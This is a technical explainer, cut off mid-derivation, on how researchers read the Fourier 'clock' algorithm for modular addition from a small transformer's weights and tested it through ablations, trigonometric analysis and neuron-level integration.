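# The Fourier Algorithm for Modular Addition: How It Was Read from Network Weights and Tested as a Causal Model

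## Modular addition, grokking and the Fourier basis

The Fourier algorithm for modular addition adds two whole numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. It turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and finds the answer from their sum. Small neural networks learn it on their own from examples of such sums. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) recovered it from the weights of one such network in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, without having predicted it or steered the training towards it. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network by working out what its parts compute. Their work became a standard example in this field because it proposes an explicit algorithm, with formulas that other people can check against the network.

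### The task and the network

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14, and 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. The general version replaces 12 with a number P and uses the numbers 0 to P-1. In the main experiment, P is the prime number 113. For example, 100 + 30 = 130, which is 17 more than 113, so 100 + 30 = 17 mod 113. The complete addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

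A network that learns this table receives each number as a separate symbol, and nothing in the input shows that 17 is next to 18. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of experiment at OpenAI in *Grokking*. They compare the task to a Sudoku, since the network is trained on some cells of the table and has to fill in the others.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network used in current language models. Its input is three symbols, "a b =", and it gives its answer at the position of the equals sign.

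1. The embedding is a learned table that replaces each symbol with a vector of 128 numbers. A second learned vector marks the symbol's position in the input.
2. Attention moves information between positions. Each of four attention heads, working in 32 dimensions, gives a weight to every symbol, and the weights sum to one. The head then adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information to the vector at the equals sign.
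3. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a bank of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU.
4. Two further matrices turn the neuron outputs into 113 logits, one raw score for each possible answer. The answer with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

The researchers left out LayerNorm, a rescaling step in most transformers that would have made the weights harder to read. In the trained network, the equals sign places only 0.1% to 0.4% of its attention on itself, so each head in effect divides its attention between a and b. The skip connection that carries the vector around the MLP to the output contributes almost nothing, so the logits are very nearly the neuron activations multiplied by one matrix, the neuron-logit map W_L, which has 113 rows and 512 columns.

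The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all 113 exponentials. Training uses the cross-entropy loss to measure error. The loss on one input is -ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A network that gives all 113 answers equal probability has p = 1/113 and a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, so a network with a higher loss would do better to ignore its input. The finished main network has a test loss of about 2.4 × 10^-7, which corresponds to a probability for the correct answer roughly one part in four million below 1.

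Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the table, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on the rest. They used the AdamW optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001 for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Each epoch was a single update, since every update used all the training pairs. The weight decay was 1, which at this learning rate shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each update, so a weight decays toward zero unless the gradient of the loss keeps restoring it. The dimensions above give the network about 226,000 weights, many times the number of training pairs, so it has ample room to store the training answers one by one.

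### Grokking

The network's training accuracy reaches 100% early, while its accuracy on unseen pairs stays low for thousands of epochs. After around 10,000 epochs, accuracy on unseen pairs climbs quickly to nearly 100%.

Power and colleagues had named this delayed generalization grokking. Their most extreme example was division modulo 97 with half the table in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect within a thousand update steps, but accuracy on the held-out half took nearly a million steps to reach the same level and improved very little before step 100,000. The delay also grew steeply as the training set shrank. For one operation on permutations, when the training set held between 25% and 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. On some operations, among them x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never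 generalized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses a small table to explain why a perfect training score doesn't show that a network has learned modular addition. Suppose a network has seen 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2, all modulo 5. A lookup table with three entries fits these data perfectly but gives no answer for 2 + 4, whereas the rule gives 1. The test pairs are the missing cells of the same finite table, so a different kind of test data can't explain a failure.

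Grokking depends on the amount of training data and on regularization, meaning any pressure towards simpler weights. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues with P = 113, networks grokked when trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs, generalized straight away with 60% or more, and did not generalize within 40,000 epochs with 10% or 20%. With P = 401 and 30% of the pairs there was no delay, presumably because 30% of a much larger table is still a lot of data. The network did not grok without weight decay, unless dropout (switching off random neurons during training) took its place. Power and colleagues did obtain their million-step example without weight decay, and Nanda and colleagues speculate that in such runs instabilities in the optimizer act as a hidden regularizer.

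Why generalization comes late is still an open question. In an influential 2023 proposal, Varma and colleagues suggest that the generalizing solution produces larger logits for the same total size of weights, so weight decay gradually favours it over memorization. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) addresses how long the changeover lasts. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace the delay to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights. They used this to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from algorithmic tasks. Nanda and colleagues divide the main network's training run into phases and find that the generalizing mechanism forms well before test accuracy rises.

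The fact that a network can add with waves does not explain why training finds them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that theories of how these networks learn tend to analyse the weights in terms of waves from the outset, and so assume that waves are relevant.

### The Fourier basis

The waves are cosines and sines on the numbers 0 to 112. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as its input x runs from 0 to 113, so its value at x is cos(w_k x) or sin(w_k x), with w_k = 2πk/113.

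Any function f on the numbers 0 to 112, however irregular, is a list of 113 values, and a weighted sum of waves reproduces it exactly:

f(x) = c + Σ [α_k cos(w_k x) + β_k sin(w_k x)], with k running from 1 to 56.

The discrete Fourier transform computes the weights. The constant c is the average of f, α_k is 2/113 times the sum of f(x) cos(w_k x) over all x, and β_k is the same with the sine. Frequencies stop at 56 because the inputs are whole numbers, where frequencies k and 113 - k give the same cosine values and sine values that differ only in sign. Frequency 57, for example, duplicates frequency 56. One constant, 56 cosines and 56 sines make 113 functions, as many as there are values to reproduce. These functions are orthogonal, meaning that the products of any two of them, taken value by value, add up to zero. Moving from the list of values to the list of weights is therefore a change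 of basis, like turning the axes of a graph, and it loses no information.

To apply this to a network, the researcher treats each row of a weight matrix as a function of the input. The embedding has 128 rows, each with one entry per number. Transforming every row and combining the results gives one strength for each wave. When a few waves account for nearly all the strength, the matrix is sparse in the Fourier basis.

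Neurons and logits depend on both inputs, so their Fourier transform is two-dimensional. A single neuron's activations over all pairs (a, b) form a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 numbers. The basis consists of every wave in a multiplied by every wave in b, such as cos(w_14 a) sin(w_14 b), with the constant counted as a wave for each input. These 12,769 products are again exactly enough to reproduce any such table.

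Waves suit modular addition because they turn a shift into a rotation. If each number x sits on a circle at the angle w_k x, adding b rotates its point by w_k b, whatever x is. Adding 113 makes k complete turns and returns every point to its place, so the rotation accounts for the remainder. At frequency 1, each step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19. The number 100 sits at 318.6 degrees and 30 at 95.6. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is 54.2 after subtracting a full turn, the angle of 17. At frequency 14, each step is about 44.6 degrees and the numbers lie on the circle in a different order, but the same addition works. Because 113 is prime, no two numbers share a point at any of the 56 frequencies. In algebraic terms, a shift mixes the cosine and sine of each frequency only with each other.

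Power and colleagues had already seen signs of this. When they projected a modular-addition network's output weights onto a plane, the numbers formed a ring on which neighbours differed by 8. A single frequency can produce such a ring. At frequency 14 modulo 113, for example, adding 8 makes 112/113 of a turn, so x + 8 lands right beside x.

Later work found the same kind of structure in other networks, though its sparsity depends on the network's design. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used a modulus of 97 and one training run for each kind of network. The transformer's embedding had 98.5% of its strength in four frequencies and the constant, while networks without attention had about 75% in their leading frequencies. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-neuron network without attention on the full addition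 table for P = 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, but together the neurons covered all 11 possible for that modulus.

Sparsity also depends on the analyst's choice of basis, so a dense spectrum may mean only that the basis is wrong. Every nonzero number modulo 113 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two of them adds their exponents modulo 112. Power and colleagues pointed out that the two tasks are indistinguishable to a network that sees only arbitrary symbols. Researchers had earlier found strength at all frequencies in networks trained on modular multiplication and suspected a messier algorithm. But for the transformer in *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), trained on multiplication modulo 113, the spectrum becomes sparse once the analyst orders the numbers by exponent before taking the Fourier transform.

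### Descriptions, causes and ablation

Every table of numbers, even random noise, has an exact Fourier expansion, so writing a network's weights as waves proves nothing by itself. Finding that a few waves are enough does reveal a pattern in the weights, but some or all of that pattern might play no part in producing the network's answers. In the main network, six frequencies stand out in the embedding, but only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) appear to matter in the later layers.

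A causal claim means something different. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) adopt an account from the philosophy of science on which X is a direct cause of Y if some outside manipulation of X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Claiming that the network uses its waves to add therefore means predicting how its output will change when someone alters them. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a network uses information just because the information is present, an inference that inspecting weights and activations alone cannot justify.

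The simplest manipulation is ablation, in which the researcher removes or replaces part of the network's computation and measures how performance changes. The researcher can set a quantity to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over all inputs (mean ablation). The target can be a neuron, an attention head or a single wave within a larger signal.

Nanda and colleagues used ablations to justify their simplification of the network. Mean-ablating the bypass around the MLP left accuracy unchanged and roughly tripled the loss, from 2.4 × 10^-7 to 7.25 × 10^-7, which is still negligible beside the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing. Zero-ablating the attention heads raised the loss to 24.3, far worse than guessing.

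Ablation results need careful interpretation. A loss of 24.3 shows that the network depends on its attention heads, but not what they compute. An ablation that does no harm doesn't prove that the missing part was unimportant, because another part of the network may compensate. Zhao adds that ablation can push a network into internal states that no real input produces, so the damage may reflect the unusual state more than the importance of the missing part. Millière and Buckner note that networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons and use one neuron for several purposes, so a local ablation can have wide effects.

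Modular addition is a good task for sorting out such questions because all its inputs can be listed. Researchers test an explanation of a language model on a sample of prompts and hope the sample is representative. Here there are only 12,769 possible inputs and 1,442,897 logits, so a computer can calculate every logit, with or without an ablation, and compare it with the prediction of a proposed algorithm. Nanda, in a later review of his own work, called the problem unusually easy because it involves a small model on a clean task. He cautioned that the techniques are very specific to it and that even a one-layer language model is far harder to interpret. For modular addition too, exhaustive checking covers only the inputs. Researchers could create endless internal states by intervening, so any test that alters the network's internals still involves choosing which alterations to try.

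## From periodic weights to a trigonometric algorithm

### How the hypothesis arose

Tom Lieberum reproduced grokking on modular subtraction and found that a single-layer transformer without LayerNorm was enough to show it. He also noticed that the network's weights and activations were strongly periodic in the inputs. Neel Nanda then led the rest of the project, including interpreting the weights. Nanda and Lieberum published the result in August 2022 as a forum post with a code notebook.

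In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) described the clues he had followed. The first was the rings of numbers that earlier papers had plotted. He also drew heat maps of single neurons, with a and b on the axes and activation as colour, and saw repeating patterns throughout the network. In the main network, for example, neuron 0's pattern repeats with frequency 42 and attention head 0's with frequency 35. These patterns led him to apply a Fourier transform to the embedding, where only six frequencies stood out.

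The Fourier transform revealed the periodic structure more reliably than looking for rings did. The usual way to look for a ring is to plot the embedding vectors along their first two principal components, the directions in which they spread most. If these two directions hold the cosine and sine of the same frequency, the numbers land on a circle. In the main network they hold waves of different frequencies, so the plot shows no circle.

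In a 2023 interview on the AXRP podcast, Nanda said that he found the algorithm after a week and a half of staring at the weights and refined it over another week or two. He stressed that it was not obvious in advance. He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the same algorithm independently, which he took as a sign that people who engage with the problem could reasonably converge on it. This makes the algorithm a natural idea, but it does not show that the network uses it.

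The January 2023 paper added three authors to the original two. Lawrence Chan examined how far the results carried over to networks with other random starting weights, architectures and prime moduli. Jess Smith ran many of the extra training experiments, and Jacob Steinhardt suggested the idea of progress measures, quantities that improve gradually before a network's performance improves suddenly. Nanda and colleagues presented the paper that year at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine learning conference.

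### What the weights contain

The embedding has sizeable strength at only six of the 56 frequencies: 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Chance would not produce this, because a Fourier transform is a rotation, and rotating a matrix of random numbers gives another matrix of random numbers. In an untrained network, any six frequencies would therefore hold only about 11% of the squared strength. Strength at a frequency suggests that the network uses it, because weight decay should shrink any wave in the embedding that no later part of the network needs.

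The other end of the network has an even simpler structure. Each column of the neuron-logit map W_L lists how much one neuron adds to the logit for every possible answer c. Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform down the columns, treating each as a function of c. This gives a list of 512 numbers, one per neuron, for every cosine and every sine. They call these lists u_k for the cosine of frequency k and v_k for the sine. Only the lists for frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 have significant size, which leaves a short formula for the entry of W_L in row c:

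W_L[c] ≈ Σ_k [cos(w_k c) u_k + sin(w_k c) v_k], with k running over the five frequencies.

The part of W_L that this formula misses has a norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) under 0.55% of W_L's norm, or roughly 0.003% when both are squared. A matrix of this shape could have rank 113, which would let the neurons change the logits in 113 independent patterns. W_L is approximately rank 10, with one pattern for each cosine and sine.

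This limits what the network can output, however its neurons work. For any pair (a, b), the 113 logits are close to a sum of five waves in c. The dot products of the neuron activations with u_k and v_k determine each wave. The attention heads and neurons therefore affect the logits almost entirely through ten numbers for each input pair.

### The algorithm step by step

Nanda and colleagues propose that the network connects its periodic input and output weights using the angle-addition formulas of school trigonometry. They call this the Fourier multiplication algorithm, and later researchers call it the Clock.

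1. For each key frequency k, the embedding turns a into the pair cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), and b into cos(w_k b), sin(w_k b).
2. Write α for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b, so that α + β is w_k(a+b). The attention heads and the MLP combine the two pairs into the cosine and sine of this summed angle:
   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β - sin α sin β
   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
3. For every possible answer c, W_L turns the angle back by w_k c:
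   cos(w_k(a+b-c)) = cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c)
4. The logit for c is the sum of these cosines over the key frequencies, each with a positive weight. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the remainder of a + b, and is smaller for every other c.

For 100 + 30 at frequency 14, the angle of 100 is 44/113 of a turn, or 140.2 degrees, with cosine -0.768 and sine 0.640. The angle of 30 is 81/113 of a turn, or 258.1 degrees, with cosine -0.207 and sine -0.978. The first formula of step 2 gives 0.159 + 0.627 = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. The angle of the right answer, 17, is 12/113 of a turn, which is also 38.2 degrees. Subtracting that angle leaves zero, and the cosine of zero is 1.

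The network can do step 1 without a built-in sine function because it needs the function at only 113 points, and the embedding is a lookup table. A row that contains the values cos(w_k 0), cos(w_k 1) and so on up to cos(w_k 112) returns the right cosine for any input. The table can store any function of the input, so a cosine is no harder to store than random numbers.

Step 3 is also easy. Its formula contains products, but the network has a separate output for each c, so cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are constants that it can store in W_L. The Fourier transform of W_L uncovered this pattern. Step 2 is harder because both factors of each product depend on the inputs, and a network made mostly of weighted sums cannot multiply two varying quantities directly.

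### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle a single frequency would be enough, because the right answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores less, but the margin is small. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 lies only one step, 1/113 of a turn, from the right one, so it scores cos(2π/113) = 0.998. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts some wrong answer exactly one step from the right one, though which answer it is depends on the frequency.

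Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A network using frequency 14 alone would have to multiply its wave by about 6,500 to put the right answer's logit ten above its closest rival's, which would make the right answer about 22,000 times as probable. Weight decay heavily penalizes weights that large.

Adding waves of different frequencies solves this, because they all peak at the right answer but have their other near-peaks in different places. The waves interfere constructively at the right answer and destructively elsewhere. The table gives the scores for the five key frequencies with equal weights. Readers can check an entry by multiplying the frequency by the size of the error, dividing the remainder modulo 113 by 113 to get a fraction of a turn, and taking the cosine of that angle.

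| Frequency | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | -0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | -0.418 | -0.651 |
| Sum | 5 | 1.395 | 2.590 |

The answer that is wrong by 8, which almost ties with the right one at frequency 14, now scores about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5. Frequency 35 accounts for most of this gap because it puts the wrong answer nearly opposite the right one on its circle. It does little against an answer that is wrong by 16, but frequencies 41 and 52 lower that answer's score. Nanda and colleagues give the value for frequency 52 at that distance as -0.56. The correct value is -0.651, since 52 × 16 = 832 leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 113, and the cosine of 41/113 of a turn is -0.651. The error does not weaken their argument, because the correct value lowers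 the wrong answer's score further.

With equal weights, the highest score of any wrong answer is 2.590. The gap between the right answer and the best wrong one has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41, so a lead of ten points now requires multiplying each wave by only about 4. The trained network weights its waves unequally. In the coefficients that Nanda and colleagues measured, the waves at frequencies 42 and 52 are about 50% taller than the other three. With those weights, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 22 and has about half the score of the right one.

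This explains why a network would use several frequencies, but not why it would use five or why it would use these particular ones. In the AXRP interview, Nanda called the choice of frequencies "basically arbitrary", and the 2022 post lists the number of frequencies among its open questions. Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned other sets of frequencies: 2, 9, 19 and 31; 40, 44 and 53; 31, 45, 49 and 52; and 17, 32, 42 and 51.

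### Which frequencies count

To obtain these lists, Nanda and colleagues take the Fourier transform of W_L and keep the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients". W_L is a sensible place to look because nearly everything the neurons contribute to the logits passes through it, whereas a frequency in the embedding may never affect the output.

Frequency 31 in the main network is such a case. It is one of the six frequencies that stand out in the embedding, but no group of neurons forms for it and W_L has no significant component there. Nanda and Lieberum wrote that they did not know why. Two of the four other networks use frequency 31, so the frequency itself is suitable. It is also unlikely to be left over from early training. The network had generalized by about epoch 14,000 and trained until epoch 40,000. Over those 26,000 updates, weight decay alone would have shrunk a weight that received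 no gradient to less than a billionth of its size. Some gradient must still support the frequency, although the network barely uses it for its answers. Strength in the weights is therefore a good guide to use, but it can fail for a particular wave.

The rule also has no numerical cutoff, so someone has to judge what counts as nontrivial. This is easy for the main network, because the components at the five frequencies are much larger than the rest. But the count depends on the matrix. In his 2024 talk, which shows the embedding, Nanda refers to six frequencies that matter, while the paper has five.

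The evidence is less clear for another network, trained on 80% of the addition table, which has only two key frequencies by this rule, 38 and 41. With two equal waves, an answer that is wrong by 3 scores 1.85 out of 2, so the network would have to multiply each wave by at least 66 for the correct answer to lead by ten points. That is possible but would require large weights. A weighted sum of the two waves accounts for only 63.9% of the variation in this network's logits, compared with 91% to 99% for the five networks trained on other shares of the table between 40% and 90%. The rule may have missed a weaker wave that the network uses, or the logits may contain something that the algorithm does not describe.

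Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay are even harder to classify. Their embeddings are not sparse in the Fourier basis. Their Gini coefficients, which run from 0 for evenly spread strength towards 1 for strength concentrated in a few places, are between 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for networks trained with weight decay. The rule still returns between five and nine key frequencies for each network. In the three networks with the lightest dropout, which reach about 99.6% accuracy on unseen pairs, waves at those frequencies reproduce 71% to 74% of the variation in the logits. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training, and that dropout forces a network to keep spare copies of its computation. A dense embedding therefore doesn't prove that a network adds in some other way.

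The choice matters because later tests take the list as given. A list that is too short makes the algorithm look worse than it is, while one that is too long makes it look better, since more waves can fit more of whatever the network does. For one of their measures, Nanda and colleagues avoided the need for a list by computing the measure for all 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, and the results were broadly similar.

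### What the weights leave open

The embedding shows that waves enter the network, and W_L shows that waves in c leave it, but neither matrix shows what happens in between. In the online reading notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a researcher in the area points out that the subtraction of c is built into W_L, but that this does not explain how the network computes a + b. Because the network answers correctly, the sum must be available by the end, however it was computed. The researcher also questions whether the network uses the angle-addition formulas.

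The doubt can be put precisely. Since W_L contains five waves and the answers are correct, the five waves together must peak at the remainder of a + b. A general form that meets this condition is

logit for c = Σ_k A_k(a,b) cos(w_k(a+b-c)),

where A_k(a,b) is the height of wave k for that pair of inputs. The Fourier multiplication algorithm makes each height a constant. But a network in which the heights varied with the difference a - b could have the same sparse embedding and the same sparse W_L. It could also be just as accurate, as long as enough of the waves stayed tall for every pair. This is a real possibility, because researchers later found networks with such varying heights and named their method the Pizza algorithm.

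Telling these apart requires the neuron activations as well as the weights. The pairs (8, 0) and (4, 4) have the same sum but different differences. If the heights are constant, the ten numbers that the neurons pass to W_L should be the same for both pairs, and along every diagonal of the addition table on which a + b is constant. Instead of plotting these diagonals directly, Nanda and colleagues fitted a single wave in a + b to each of the ten numbers, which reproduced between 93% and 98% of the variation.

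## How the attention heads and MLP neurons multiply waves

The fits to the ten numbers indicate that cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) are available in the neurons, but they don't show how a network that mostly adds and clips computes these terms from separate waves in a and b.

The network needs some kind of multiplication to combine a and b. If each logit were a function of a plus a function of b, right answers would on average score no higher than wrong ones. This is because each value of a and each value of b occurs exactly once among the 113 pairs that sum to c, so the average logit for c over those pairs would equal its average over all pairs. He et al. tested this on a network trained on addition modulo 23. When they replaced the ReLU with the identity function, which leaves only addition, accuracy fell to 4.1%, about the 1 in 23 expected from guessing.

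### Products in the attention heads

A head adds together a vector v(a) for the first number and a vector v(b) for the second, each multiplied by an attention weight. The weights depend on the inputs too, so the output contains products. Since the heads almost ignore the equals sign, the two weights are A and 1 - A, and the output is

A v(a) + (1 - A) v(b) = ½[v(a) + v(b)] + (A - ½)[v(a) - v(b)].

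The last term multiplies two functions of the inputs. The product has the right form if both functions are waves of the same frequency.

To set A, the head looks up a score for each number and applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, to the difference between the two scores. In the main network, a single wave explains between 92.4% and 99.1% of the variance of each head's scores. The sigmoid could spoil this, because the score differences range from about -5 to 5, where the curve is nearly flat at both ends. But Nanda and colleagues found that a straight line explains 97.5% of the sigmoid's variance, and that putting the line in its place slightly lowered the test loss, from 2.41 × 10^-7 to 2.12 × 10^-7. The weight on a is therefore close to

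A ≈ ½ + α[cos(w_k a) - cos(w_k b)] + β[sin(w_k a) - sin(w_k b)].

The table gives the fitted values, with the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the share of a quantity's variation that a fitted formula reproduces.

| Head | Frequency of the weights | α | β | FVE | Waves in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | -0.26 | -0.14 | 99.03% | almost only 35 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | -0.04 | 98.49% | all five |
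| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | -0.05 | 99.07% | almost only 52 |
| 3 | 42 | -0.26 | 0.04 | 97.91% | all five |

The formula is an approximation even for head 2, where it fits best. It gives weights from about -0.09 to 1.09, but attention weights must lie between 0 and 1.

Heads 0 and 2 multiply. Write their weight as ½ + γ[cos(wa + θ) - cos(wb + θ)], which is the same formula with α and β turned into a size γ and a phase θ, and take one component of v(a) to be cos(wa + η). Trigonometry turns the last term of the output into

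γ [1 - cos(w(a-b))] [cos(θ - η) - cos(w(a+b) + θ + η)].

The attention head's output contains a wave in a + b, which the algorithm needs, but the wave's height depends on a - b. The height is zero when a equals b, because moving attention between two identical numbers doesn't change the output, and greatest when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle.

Heads 1 and 3 have almost opposite coefficients, so their weights on a add up to about 1, and they attach almost the same vector v to each number. Their outputs therefore add up to

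A v(a) + (1 - A) v(b) + (1 - A) v(a) + A v(b) = v(a) + v(b).

The products cancel, including those between frequency 42 and the other frequencies in v, leaving an amplified sum of the two embeddings. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and the network uses two heads to scale it back up.

The heads thus supply products only at frequencies 35 and 52. At frequencies 14, 41 and 42, the neurons receive little more than sums of waves, so they must multiply the waves.

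### What clipping does to a sum of waves

Take a neuron whose input is z = cos(wa + φ1) + cos(wb + φ2), where the phases φ1 and φ2 say how far along each wave starts. A sum of two cosines is also a product:

z = 2 cos D cos S, with S = (w(a+b) + φ1 + φ2)/2 and D = (w(a-b) + φ1 - φ2)/2.

The sum a + b is already there, but at half the angle the algorithm needs. Clipping supplies the doubling. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, because the two halves add up to z when z is positive and cancel when it is negative. The first half is linear and produces nothing new. The second is

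|z|/2 = |cos D| |cos S|.

Taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the cosine upwards, so |cos S| repeats twice as often as cos S. Its Fourier series is

|cos S| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos 2S - (4/15π) cos 4S + ...

Since 2S = w(a+b) + φ1 + φ2, the neuron's output contains

(4/3π) |cos((w(a-b) + φ1 - φ2)/2)| cos(w(a+b) + φ1 + φ2).

The coefficient 4/(3π) is about 0.42, and the next wave in the series is only a fifth as strong. The neuron produces a wave in a + b using only addition and clipping. The wave's height varies with a - b, as it does in the attention heads and the Pizza algorithm.

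### Squaring, and how the unwanted terms cancel

A neuron's output also contains the linear half, waves in a - b and the higher terms of the series. These are easiest to follow in a network whose neurons square their input. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, analysed such a network because its arithmetic can be written out in full. With x = cos(wa + φ1) and y = cos(wb + φ2), the neuron computes

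(x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y²,

and the middle term is the product:

2xy = cos(w(a+b) + φ1 + φ2) + cos(w(a-b) + φ1 - φ2).

The neuron then adds its output to the logit for each c, multiplied by a weight cos(wc + ψ). This product is a sum of waves, each with its own phase. Gromov sets ψ to φ1 + φ2, which removes the phase from the wanted wave, cos(w(a+b-c)). That wave is then the same in every neuron of frequency w, so the neurons' contributions to it add up. The other waves have phases that differ between neurons, and they nearly cancel if those phases are spread around the circle.

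| Wave added to the logit for c | Strength | Leftover phase, separate φ1 and φ2 | Leftover phase, φ1 = φ2 = φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b - c | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2a - c | 1/4 | φ1 - φ2 | 0 |
| 2b - c | 1/4 | φ2 - φ1 | 0 |
| a + b + c | 1/2 | 2φ1 + 2φ2 | 4φ |
| a - b - c | 1/2 | -2φ2 | -2φ |
| a - b + c | 1/2 | 2φ1 | 2φ |
| 2a + c | 1/4 | 3φ1 + φ2 | 4φ |
| 2b + c | 1/4 | φ1 + 3φ2 | 4φ |
| c alone | 1 | φ1 + φ2 | 2φ |

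The last column covers networks that use the same weights for both inputs, as the transformer does when its attention is even. Two unwanted waves then remain, each half as strong as the wanted one, and they raise the logits for the answers 2a and 2b. He and colleagues prove a matching result for squaring neurons that share their input weights and cover every frequency equally. The logits have a peak at a + b and two false peaks of half the height at 2a and 2b. The correct answer still has the highest logit, and training can increase its lead without limit by enlarging the weights. Their proof requires the doubled and quadrupled phases to cancel within each frequency group, and these are the phases left in the table.

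Gromov's formula for the weights becomes more accurate as the network gets wider, because the cancellation is more complete with more neurons. The same weights also work with ReLU neurons, but the network must be wider. At the same width, trained networks did better than the formula with random phases, because the optimizer can find phases that cancel more completely than random ones.

The swap experiment by He and colleagues supports this account for ReLU. When they replaced ReLU after training, the network kept 100% accuracy with |x|, x² or x⁴ but scored 3.6% with x³, no better than with the identity. The functions that work are symmetric about zero and produce the doubling, which odd functions such as x and x³ do not. Without the doubling, nothing useful remains once the phases cancel.

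### The neurons as numerical integration

For ReLU, spreading the phases has a second description. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, fixed every attention weight at one half, so that the heads could only add, and trained transformers with 512 neurons on addition modulo 59. A neuron's phase φ is then the same for both inputs. The neurons of one frequency together compute a sum over many values of φ, and with enough neurons a sum becomes an integral:

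∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b-c)), with φ running once around the circle.

The factor |cos(w(a-b)/2)| is the same for every neuron of a given frequency, so it stays outside the integral. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of that integral. The neuron's phase sets the position and height of its rectangle, and the size of the neuron's weights sets the rectangle's width. The 2/3 comes from the coefficient 4/(3π) in the Fourier series, halved and multiplied by π.

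Surprisingly few rectangles are enough. One example uses five neurons with evenly spaced phases to add 100 and 30 at frequency 14, where the angles are 140.2 and 258.1 degrees. Each neuron adds its output to two totals, multiplied by the cosine of twice its phase in one and by minus the sine of twice its phase in the other.

| Phase φ | Input | Output after clipping | Added to the cosine total | Added to the sine total |
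|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | -0.975 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 72° | 0.020 | 0.020 | -0.016 | -0.012 |
| 144° | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.305 | 0.939 |
| 216° | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.182 | -0.561 |
| 288° | -0.623 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.471 | 0.366 |

A cosine-to-sine ratio of 0.471 to 0.366 gives an angle of 37.8 degrees. The true angle of the sum is 38.2 degrees, and the nearest other answer on this circle is 3.2 degrees from the true one. If the five neurons did not clip their inputs, both totals would be exactly zero.

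Yip and colleagues tested each part of this account in a network with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. A single frequency explained more than 96% of the variance in most neurons' inputs and more than 98% in most neurons' output weights. The output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, and a linear fit between them had an R² (a measure of fit equivalent to FVE) above 0.99 at frequency 12. The phases at that frequency covered the circle with an average gap of 0.054 radians, about 3 degrees. The gaps varied about as much as those between randomly scattered points, so the phases do not form a regular grid. Even so, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5% on average.

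Many networks follow this pattern, but not all. In 100 of 151 networks with different random starts, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies, apart from neurons with a mainly constant input. Of those 100, 78 doubled the phase with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency, and 54 met the test for evenly spread phases. Yip and colleagues then derived guaranteed error bounds from the integral, a stricter use of it than these fits.

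The integral leaves a weakness in place. Its height factor falls to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, and for such a pair the frequency tells the network nothing. Yip and colleagues found that the networks patch this with a weaker second wave in each neuron. In about 84% of neurons the second-strongest frequency is twice the main one, and its phase is about 2φ plus half a turn. At double the frequency a sum of waves already contains the full angle:

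cos(2wa + χ) + cos(2wb + χ) = 2 cos(w(a-b)) cos(w(a+b) + χ).

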